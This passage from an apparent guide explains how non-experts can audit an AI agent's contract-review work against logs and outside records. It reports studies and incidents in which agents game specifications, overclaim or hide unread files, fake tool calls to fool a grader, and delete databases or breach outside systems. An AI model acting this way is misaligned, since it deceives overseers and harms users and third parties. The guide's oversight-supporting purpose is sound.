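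*The Coverage Selection Gap* also separates criteria that the system never generated from those it generated but ranked too low to keep. A non-expert can make the same ranking mistake, and might delete the line about address clauses as a formality. Keeping the long list and letting the lawyer shorten it is safer. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) suggests comparing lists from different models, because disagreements can show where a person should look more closely.

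### What a checklist still misses

A checklist covers only the errors that somebody has thought of. The dietitians added safety criteria after they had seen what the AI systems wrote, and one of these criteria ruled out two diets because an answer had recommended them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls such changes criteria drift. Participants in its study added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and one said it was hard to know "until you see it".

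This is a good reason to try the agent on perhaps ten varied contracts, with no permission to send anything, and revise the conditions before the full run. But participants in that study also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model had produced, so once the full run has started, the firm can add a condition but should not loosen one because the agent failed it. Even then, both the trial and the checklist may fail to account for a contract that the parties amended by e-mail years ago.

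### Instructions followed to the letter

An agent can meet every condition and still defeat the purpose. Suppose one unwanted supplier charges an exit fee larger than another year's subscription. The agent sends the notice on time and to the right address, as instructed, and the firm loses money. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes such failures as satisfying the letter of a request while violating its spirit or its unstated limits.

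Sometimes an agent exploits the wording of the test. Told to quote a supporting clause for every contract, it might quote any sentence that contains the word "term". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tasks in which models could score highly through actions that nobody intended. Every model tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, substantially increased the behaviour. Countermeasures applied while the models were in use reduced it but did not eliminate it. The tasks were designed to have loopholes, so the rates don't carry over to contract review, but the result is a reason not to treat meeting the conditions as proof that the agent did what you intended.

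Better checking software does not remove this gap. Ding and colleagues note that a proof checker can confirm a formal proof but not that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. Someone has to compare the two, and for the contracts that is the operator, who knows what the firm wanted.

The instruction should therefore include its purpose and the outcomes to avoid: "We want to stop paying for services we no longer use. Don't end a contract if leaving costs more than staying; set it aside and ask us." *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* also pairs a goal with an outcome to avoid. In one task, a manager must receive an e-mail saying that an employee needs a day off, but must not learn anything about another person's health.

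Telling an agent how much damage an action could do may not stop it from overstepping. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cues about potential damage had only a weak effect on whether agents did so. If a mistake would be serious, withholding permission for the action is safer than warning the agent about it.

### When too much is expert-only

After sorting the claims, the firm may find that only an expert can check the ones that matter most. It can then narrow the task, for example by having the agent handle only contracts on a standard form that a lawyer has already examined and pass the rest to a person. Sorting the contracts needs a simple rule, such as an exact match with the standard text, or that step will also require expert judgement.

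The firm could also make the work reversible by letting the agent prepare notices but not send them. The legal questions remain, but the firm has time to get them answered. A lawyer could approve one template and the rules for filling it in, then review each contract that doesn't fit.

Some work is better left to a person. Tomašev and colleagues observe that when the stakes are high, the cost of monitoring and assurance can make an agent more expensive than a person. The cheaper choice can differ between parts of the same job. A lawyer needs a long time to read 400 contracts but not to write a few notices, so the firm could have the agent read the contracts and the lawyer check the relevant clauses and write the notices.

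## Comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions

After the agent finishes, the employee can check each statement in its report by looking in the run record for the action that would make it true. This takes almost no knowledge of contract law.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on tasks that involved reviewing many files. In 55% of runs, the agent left files unread and gave a report that hid this. Many of these reports contained an *overclaim*, a statement that the run record contradicts, such as claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened. You can identify an overclaim by comparing the report with the record, without knowing why the agent made it or whether the rest of its work is good.

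### Checking one claim at a time

The employee starts by splitting the report into claims that could each be true or false independently. "All 400 reviewed, 62 renew automatically, 18 notices sent" contains three claims. Claims are harder to separate in longer reports. "I reviewed the contracts and confirmed the notice addresses" contains two, and the second could be false even if the first is true.

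For each claim, the employee writes down which logged action would make it true, preferably before opening the record, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever is there as evidence. They then look for that action and mark the claim *supported* if the record shows it was done to the right file or message, *contradicted* if the record is incompatible with the claim, and *not established* if the record isn't enough to decide.

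For the contracts, the result might look like this (the example and its figures are invented):

| Claim | Action that would make it true | What the run record shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 contracts reviewed | Calls that returned the text of all 400 files | Text from 371 files | Contradicted |
| 62 renew automatically | None; the record can only show that the agent received the clauses | Renewal clauses for the listed contracts, and nothing from 29 files | Not established |
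| 18 notices sent | 18 messages that the mail system accepted | 18 accepted messages | Supported |

The employee can get the figure of 371 by exporting the record to a spreadsheet, keeping only the calls that returned text from a contract, removing repeats and comparing the file names with the list of files in the folder. The total number of calls would be misleading, since an agent that opens some contracts twice can make 400 calls but see only 371 files. A call that failed or returned a blank page from a scanned contract doesn't count. A text search can return a line from a contract that the agent never opened, but that doesn't meet the firm's first acceptance condition, which requires the full text.

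The comparison also gives the employee the names of the 29 missing contracts. They can check whether any of these appear among the 62 listed or the 18 terminated, since an entry for an unread contract must be based on a guess or another document. They can then tell the agent to read the 29 contracts. If it says it has done so, they can repeat the comparison to check that claim.

A claim can also be too vague to mark. In one run that Smyth and colleagues describe, the agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but the agent had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents. Another agent said it had "cross-checked" 240 files, but it had opened only 21. When a report uses verbs like these, the employee should ask how many files the agent read in full, in part and not at all, and then check those numbers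 instead.

### How often agents overclaim about their reading

OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, consists of five file-review tasks. Three concern software projects: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Another asks the agent to check 240 mathematical proofs, and the last asks for a work plan based on 519 documents. Twelve models were tested, eight proprietary and four with openly available weights. The files for each task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so lack of space doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

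Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks. That left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as read if any tool call returned at least one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs.

An AI judge then compared the reports from those 774 incomplete runs with the list of unread files. It classified 52.8% of the reports as falsely claiming a complete review and 27.5% as not mentioning the gap. These are the 80.4% that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. The remaining 19.6% disclosed that the review was incomplete. In the most extreme case they describe, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

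Every model's reports misled the reader in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but how they misled varied by model. Grok-4.6's reports contained an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 66%. An operator who looks only for false statements would miss most of that model's misleading reports, which is another reason to compare file names as well as checking the agent's wording.

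Some reports were honest. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, listed the groups they came from, and said the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder.

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. The table shows how often the final report omitted these defects.

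| Run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---:|
| Agent saw part of every file | 32.4% |
| Files unread, report claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Files unread, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Files unread, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that saw part of every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't, so the unread files explain most of the difference. The false claim presumably didn't cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were on the proofs, where defects were hard to find, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

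Some agents can hand part of the work to *subagents*, other AI agents that they start and direct. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 trials with six models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell because far fewer reviews were incomplete, but readers were even less likely to learn that a file had gone unread.

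It is less clear why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that looks finished, because a grader who sees only the final message can't tell whether the agent completed the review. They point out that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to such graders and later trained models to admit failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. OverclaimBench did not test whether training explains the false claims. Asking agents to describe their coverage is evidently not enough to get an accurate account, since the task instructions asked them to describe how they had scoped their review.

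The figures come from five file-review tasks and would probably be lower for easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

The AI judge is another possible source of error. When Smyth and colleagues had it classify each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. The judge was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time. The finding that agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs doesn't depend on the judge, because a program did the counting.

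Leaving files unread can also be legitimate. Someone auditing a large software project might reasonably search it for risky code and read only what turns up. This doesn't excuse the agent in the contract example, because the firm told it to review every contract.

### False claims in everyday work

OverclaimBench used tasks that researchers wrote, whereas *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of software developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers compared 435 work reports with the records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more such claims.

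To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Overstated success was the most common kind, at 69.3%. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted had not arrived.

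This limits what a non-expert can find in the record. About a fifth of the 339 claims misreported an action, a count or a test result, or credited real work to the wrong item. Someone without training could catch many of these by comparing names and numbers. Some overstatements are also easy to see, such as a claim to have changed every item on a list when a few are untouched. But in 71 cases, the agent promised behaviour under conditions that its program did not handle, and noticing this generally requires understanding the program. In the contract example, "all 18 notices are valid" would be such a claim, and the employee should mark it as not established however many supporting actions appear in the record.

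An agent may credit work to the wrong item, which is easy to miss because the evidence appears to be in order. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had examined the previous version. The employee could meet the same problem if the folder contains both an expired contract and a current one for the same supplier. The agent might quote a renewal clause accurately but take it from the expired contract, so the employee has to compare the file name and date as well as the words.

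In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers. They used SWE-chat, as Yang and colleagues did, so the two sets of results are not independent. Across 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

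The report has to be shorter than the log, so the employee can confirm every claim in it and still have checked only a small part of what the agent did. The rest may include actions that nobody asked for. To find them, the employee has to start from the log and compare the actions in it with the instruction.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. The firm required a written restatement before the work started. On this evidence, a final report that matches the restatement is only weak evidence that the agent did what it said, because the two texts can agree with each other and still differ from the log.

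Users complain about false reports too. *Babysitting AI Agents* classified 6,623 descriptions of agent failures that people had posted on Reddit, and 679 of them (10.3%) concerned an agent reporting actions it never took. One user later found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. People post about failures that they notice and that annoy them, so the 10.3% figure doesn't measure how often agents overclaim. In the paper's follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated different kinds of failure. They tended to rate the more serious kinds as harder to notice, and false reports of actions were among those rated both serious and hard to notice.

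### Using software to compare claims with the record

Checking a long report by hand is tedious, and an AI system can do a first pass. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the claims in a report and compare each one with the record. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. F1 combines two measures:

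F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and R is recall, another name for the catch rate. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. The average is flattering here because the detector did better on the faithful claims. For an operator, it is more useful to know that FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones.

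The same model did much worse when Yang and colleagues gave it the same records and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4%. The better result came from a procedure that checks reported observations, the source of each piece of evidence, the scope of completed work and technical explanations. The test did not show which part of the procedure helped.

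A different AI checker accepted far too many unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that simple rules could not match to an action. They checked 99 of these claims by hand and found support in the log for 36%, whereas the model had marked 67% as supported. The model had caught only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run a test.

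These were the harder claims left over after the rules had handled the rest, so the two results are not directly comparable. They do show that knowing an AI compared the report with the log tells you little unless you also know its catch rate. Both studies concern software, so FaithDetector may not do as well on contracts.

### Making a long log readable

The record of 400 contract reviews has at least 400 entries, and probably many more counting searches, failed calls and repeated attempts. Nobody will read all of it carefully.

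A person checking an agent's report can safely skip much of the record of its actions. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined logs from 96 tasks in which agents looked things up on websites, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Two researchers labelled each of the 1,177 steps according to whether a person would need it to trace or verify the answer. They judged only 297 steps (25.23%) necessary, such as entering a search, choosing a filter or reading the page with the answer. Most of the others involved loading pages, scrolling, failed attempts or searches that found nothing useful.

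The paper's system, also called HANSEL, is designed to pick out the useful pages. It reopens each page with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and highlights the relevant parts. An ordinary link would often open the page without those settings. In the apartment example, a user can see that the agent searched in the wrong location and correct the search on the page.

HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had labeled as important, so it missed about one in seven. Of the pages it selected, 80.2% were labeled as important. A selection like this also can't include a contract that the agent never opened, so the employee should count the files in the complete record before looking at any selection.

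Zhang and colleagues then tested the system with 14 people. Among the tasks that participants completed correctly, those done with HANSEL took significantly less time and felt like less effort. This doesn't show that people caught more of the agent's mistakes, because the comparison leaves out the tasks they got wrong. It also doesn't show how well the system would work for someone checking a subject they don't understand. In earlier user studies cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, a different interface for finding errors in agents' logs improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

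The employee can get some of the same benefit without special software by filtering the record for one claim at a time. To check a notice to a particular supplier, searching for the contract number might leave half a dozen entries, showing that the agent opened the contract, received the renewal clause, calculated the deadline and sent the message. To check "all 400 reviewed", the employee needs only the file names and the amount of text returned.

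### Whether the record can be trusted

The comparison is only as reliable as the record, and a record that the agent can edit is not independent evidence. For example, a spreadsheet headed "contracts reviewed" that the agent filled in is part of its report, even if it looks like a record.

An agent may tamper with the record of its actions. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test in July 2026. Some of the agents expected a scoring program to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to falsify them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls. This case was extreme, and an agent reviewing contracts is much less likely to try anything similar. Still, storing the log where the agent has no write permission is an easy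 precaution.

Even an unaltered log can mislead, because the agent chooses which commands to run. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean". A later check found an error, and the line the agent kept can appear even when there are errors. An agent can also run a command that prints a sentence it has written, which then appears in the log as output. The employee should therefore read the commands as well as their output.

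The record must also be complete, including failed calls and the full text that calls returned. If it contains every tool call, a missing action contradicts the agent's claim to have taken it; otherwise, the employee can only mark the claim as not established. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines, which a log of file names alone would not show.

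Subagents often cause gaps in the record. Smyth and colleagues found that agent programs differ in how they store subagents' activity, and they had to collect those logs separately before counting files. If the contract agent gave 29 files to a subagent whose log the firm never saved, its report may be true and the count of 371 wrong. The employee should rule this out before concluding that the agent overclaimed. The small trial before the full run is a good time to tell the agent to use a subagent for one contract and check whether that file appears in the log.

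When each action happened also matters. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that a set of changes already included a correction, but the project had accepted those changes more than an hour before the agent created the correction. In the contract example, suppose the record shows that the agent sent a notice at 10:14 and first opened the contract at 11:02. The agent did both, but it can't have based the notice on its reading of the contract.

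For important actions, the firm can compare the run record with one kept by another system. The mail provider's delivery log should show the same 18 messages to the same addresses. The document system may record when each file was opened. If two records disagree, the employee can't rely on either for that claim until they find out which is wrong.

### Stated reasoning is testimony

Many logs also contain text that the model wrote between its actions, such as "I have now gone through all the contracts in this folder". The agent produced this text in the same way as its final report, so it is a claim about the work and needs checking too. It is easy to mistake for part of the record because it is timestamped and sits between the tool calls.

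The text may not be the model's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that the logs hold summaries. Like Smyth and colleagues, they also cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what led to its answer.

What the agent wrote can still help the employee decide what to check first. If it wrote "the scanned files are slow, so I'll sample a few", the employee should start with the scanned files. A statement that the agent was careful deserves no weight by itself. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect false completion reports from a model's internal states instead of its words, but customers of a commercial AI service don't normally have access to those states.

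### An accurate report of bad work

The work can still be bad even if the agent reads the remaining 29 contracts and corrects its list, and the employee finds that the record now supports every claim about the agent's actions. In OverclaimBench, agents left about one in six planted defects unreported even when they had received every line needed to find them.

Smyth and colleagues looked more closely at this with the mathematical proofs, giving a model a single file with a faulty step and asking it to sign off the proof. In the runs where it approved the file, the model described the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the model may have recalled the familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. An agent could do the same with a contract. It might report that the contract renews automatically, as most contracts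 of that type do, when an unusual clause requires both parties to agree to a renewal. The run record would correctly show that the agent had received the clause.

Employees can find some of these errors by reading the clause beside the agent's description of it. Others require testing the result, for example with items whose answers are already known. When the agent sent the notice to the account manager instead of the supplier's registered office, its report was accurate and the record was complete. Both show where the notice went, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy.

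## Looking for actions that nobody asked for

An agent can carry out every step of its instructions and also do something nobody asked for. It might delete a file that looks like a duplicate, change a setting, or write to a supplier the firm never mentioned. These are *out-of-scope actions*, which the instructions neither require nor allow. An agent that takes one has not done what it was told, even if everything it delivers is correct.

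Checking the result can't show whether the agent also did something nobody asked for. The list of 62 contracts would look the same if the agent had also deleted three files after reading them. The agent's report could leave out the deletion without making a false claim, since "18 notices sent" stays true whatever else the agent did. In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, cited in *Babysitting AI Agents*, people often felt regret after an agent went beyond what they had meant to authorise, even when they rated the result as successful.

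The employee therefore has to list everything the agent could access, compare the state of each item before and after the work, and check both states against records that other organisations keep.

### Listing what the agent could reach

The list should cover everything the agent was able to read, change or send, whether or not the task needed it. In the contract example, the firm gave the agent a folder and a mailbox. Besides sending messages, the agent could use the mailbox to read or delete old correspondence, forward incoming mail or set up automatic replies. If the firm's other services send password-reset links to that address, the agent could get into those services too. The folder may also contain someone's login details.

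The settings pages of the mail and file services show most of what the agent can access, but settings can be wrong. The employee can test them by signing in with the agent's account and trying to open a folder it shouldn't have access to. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses makes the later steps easier, because the agent almost certainly made any change that appears under that name.

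### Comparing before and after

Just before the agent starts, the employee saves a list of the files in the folder, with their sizes and, if the system offers it, a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so even a one-letter change normally produces a different code. For the mailbox, counting the messages in each folder and taking screenshots of the forwarding and reply settings is enough. When the agent finishes, the employee repeats these steps and compares the results. The agent should have added one list of contracts and 18 sent messages, and any other difference needs an explanation.

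In *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a user describes checking an agent's work after it reported deleting 474 files from a folder of notes. Version control software had kept the folder's earlier states, so the user could count the deletions. The user also opened four files that the agent said it had kept and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. None of these checks found a discrepancy.

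The same user ran eight other agents that night. Each accurately reported success, but none had updated a shared tracking document, because each had left it to the others. The user noticed this only by considering the eight reports together. The user also found that a month-old note about how much work remained was wrong, because other work had since changed the files. A comparison with a month-old snapshot would be misleading for the same reason.

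A before-and-after comparison misses actions that leave no difference. The agent could copy a confidential contract to an outside website, and the folder would look untouched. It could also send a message and then delete it from sent mail. To find such actions, the employee needs a record that the agent could not change.

### Records that other organisations keep

| What the agent could reach | Before-and-after comparison | Outside record |
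|---|---|---|
| Contract folder | File names, sizes and checksums | The cloud provider's log of who opened or downloaded each file |
| Mailbox | Messages per folder, forwarding and reply settings | The mail server's log, and suppliers' replies |
| Payment card, if it has one | Balance | The bank statement |
| The internet | Usually nothing to compare | The network provider's log, and complaints from outsiders |

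Suppose the mail server's log shows 19 outgoing messages from the agent's mailbox, but the agent reported sending 18 and the run record also shows 18. The extra line could be harmless, because some servers write a line for each recipient, so a notice copied to a second address appears twice. The employee compares the lines with the notices by recipient and time, and 18 match. The remaining message was sent at 16:20, two hours after the agent finished, to a supplier that the firm wants to keep.

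The comparison of mailbox settings explains this, because it shows an automatic reply that wasn't there in the morning. The agent had set it up for suppliers who wrote back about their notices, but anyone who writes gets a message saying that the firm is ending their contract. The supplier had only asked about an invoice. The run record shows the agent creating the reply, but the employee had filtered the record for sent messages and had no reason to look for a change of settings.

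The employee can see that nobody asked for this, switch the reply off and phone the supplier without a lawyer's help. Only an expert can judge whether the message affects the contract. Checking the server's log again a few days later also helps, because automatic replies, scheduled messages and standing payments continue after the agent has stopped.

Outside records can survive a deletion too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but outside researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. Anyone who opened that history could have seen that something was wrong.

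### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who is not a programmer, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's database of business executives' contacts. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's posts, that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system.

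The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin repeated the claim, then added that the agent was wrong because the rollback had worked.

Lemkin could have checked the claim about recovery without any programming. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverts changes to the database. He could also test the claim by trying the rollback, which settled the question. A rollback discards everything done since the saved state, so it is safer to first copy whatever is left or ask the company's support staff.

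The weakness that made the deletion possible was harder for Lemkin to see. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development, where software is built and tested, had deleted data from production, the live version that people use. SFist (2025) reports that one of the fixes he announced was to separate the two databases. Lemkin wrote that his technology chief had taught him never to touch a production database, but he could not tell from that whether Replit's system enforced the rule. He could have asked the company, or had the agent change one dummy record and checked whether the live app changed too.

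The agent also said that it had "panicked", but this is no more reliable as evidence of the cause than its statement about the rollback was about recovery. The public account is based largely on Lemkin's posts, his chats with the agent and Replit's response, so it doesn't establish why the agent ran the command.

The timing of a check also matters, because some changes can be reversed only for a limited time. Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, describes how to restore a production database to an earlier point in time, but one of Replit's paid plans keeps only seven days of history. A user on that plan who waited two weeks to compare the database with its earlier state could discover that data was lost and have no way to restore it.

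Such deletions continued after that fix, and involved another company's model. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises press reports from July 2026 that an OpenAI model had deleted users' files and entire databases without consent.

### Two breaches that took months to find

Lemkin was likely to notice because his own data was missing. When an agent gets into someone else's system without destroying anything, people can take much longer to find out.

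On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no private data about individuals. A person reading the agent's answer would probably have noticed nothing odd, since a figure for medical spending looks the same whichever file it came from.

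Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on e-mails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company e-mailed a government inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the e-mail almost 36 hours later, about 12 weeks after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

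The portal's operator had not found the breach on its own. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. An outside record is therefore of little use if nobody reads it. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

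Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar problem in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security exercises, in incidents dating back to April. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the machines connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes the company as saying that neither it nor the partner that ran the exercises had known about the mistake.

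Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* says that the company halted its security tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. The records had been there for up to three months. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

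According to Anthropic, the models in most of these incidents wrongly believed the systems were not real. An agent with that belief could describe its actions honestly and still give no warning, because it would report an attack on a real company as a step in the exercise.

### Rebuilding events from very large logs

Anthropic and OpenAI were examining their own models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders investigated after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August trying to find out how agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had come to act together.

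The investigators worked from a dump of 1.2 million entries from a store that the agents had used as a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

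To find out how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A firm can do the same on a small scale by taking messages from the mail server's log and looking for each one in the run record. In the contract example, the firm would find the nineteenth message this way.

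Nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the reading had misled the investigators on purpose, since the model they ran on had also taken part in the attack.

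Specialists can misread such material too. The investigators thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data. The company set the dates the investigation covered, chose the first set of about 285 transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published text. When it later supplied a much larger set, the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. Some transcripts had gaps. The faked tool calls that METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

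### Which traces a non-expert can read

| Case | What a non-expert could have read or tested | What took specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Whether the contacts were there, what the guide said about recovery | How the agent had been able to change the live database |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's e-mail about the breach | Confirming the weakness and tracing what the agent had opened |
| Anthropic's tests | Whether a test machine could open a website | Finding three incidents among 141,006 runs |
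| Hugging Face | A single message, with someone to explain the terms | Linking messages to agents and putting events in order |

A non-expert can read a trace of an ordinary event, such as a message to a supplier, a payment or a missing file, if they know what should be there. The employee can spot a nineteenth message because they expect 18. Nobody has a similar expectation for a web server's log, where a request that gets past a restriction may look much like thousands of normal ones. Even with OpenAI's e-mail, the Australian agency's security staff needed help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September.

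The amount of material to review also matters. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models review around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Information Age. A small firm can't afford a review on that scale, but it can limit what there is to review. If the agent can read the contracts but not change them, and can write only to addresses the firm has approved, the firm has far fewer places to check for out-of-scope actions.

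If the employee finds one anyway, they should first withdraw the agent's access. They should then save the logs promptly, before any cleanup, because many services delete old entries automatically. Asking the agent to undo the damage would let it change the evidence. The employee can then decide whether they can follow the trace themselves, as with the automatic reply, or should pay someone who investigates computer incidents. An unexplained sign-in to another of the firm's services should go to the specialist, even if nothing there seems to have changed.

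## Testing the result without knowing the right answer

The list of 62 can be wrong even when the records show that the agent opened all 400 contracts, sent the notices and changed nothing else. The firm can't compare the list with a correct one, because it wouldn't have needed the agent if it already had one.

Software testers call this the oracle problem. A *test oracle* is any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the ground truth as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, but says nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. When no automatic method is available, testers rely on a person who knows the norms of the field. The firm has no such person, so it has to use partial oracles, which detect some errors and miss others.

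Barr and colleagues compare a practical oracle D with the ground truth G. For a piece of work a,

D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a)

An oracle, meaning a way to judge whether work is correct, is sound if it accepts only correct work and complete if it accepts all correct work. Most tests that a layperson can run are not sound and are complete at best. Failing a complete test proves that something is wrong, but passing it proves much less if the test also accepts some wrong work.

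### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares figures that must agree if the work is right. In this invented example, the agent's two categories, 62 and 338, must add up to 400. The employee should also match contract numbers, because a list that includes one contract twice and omits another still has 400 entries.

Totals can match even when contracts are in the wrong categories. Reconciliation finds more errors when one of the figures comes from a source the agent didn't produce, such as the firm's accounts. Suppose the agent lists a cleaning contract as having ended in 2024, but the firm has paid the cleaner every month since. The contract may have renewed, or the firm may have signed a new one that isn't in the folder. Either way, the employee knows which contract to check. The accounts don't help with a contract in its first term, because the payments look the same whether or not it will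 renew.

### Tracing claims to their sources

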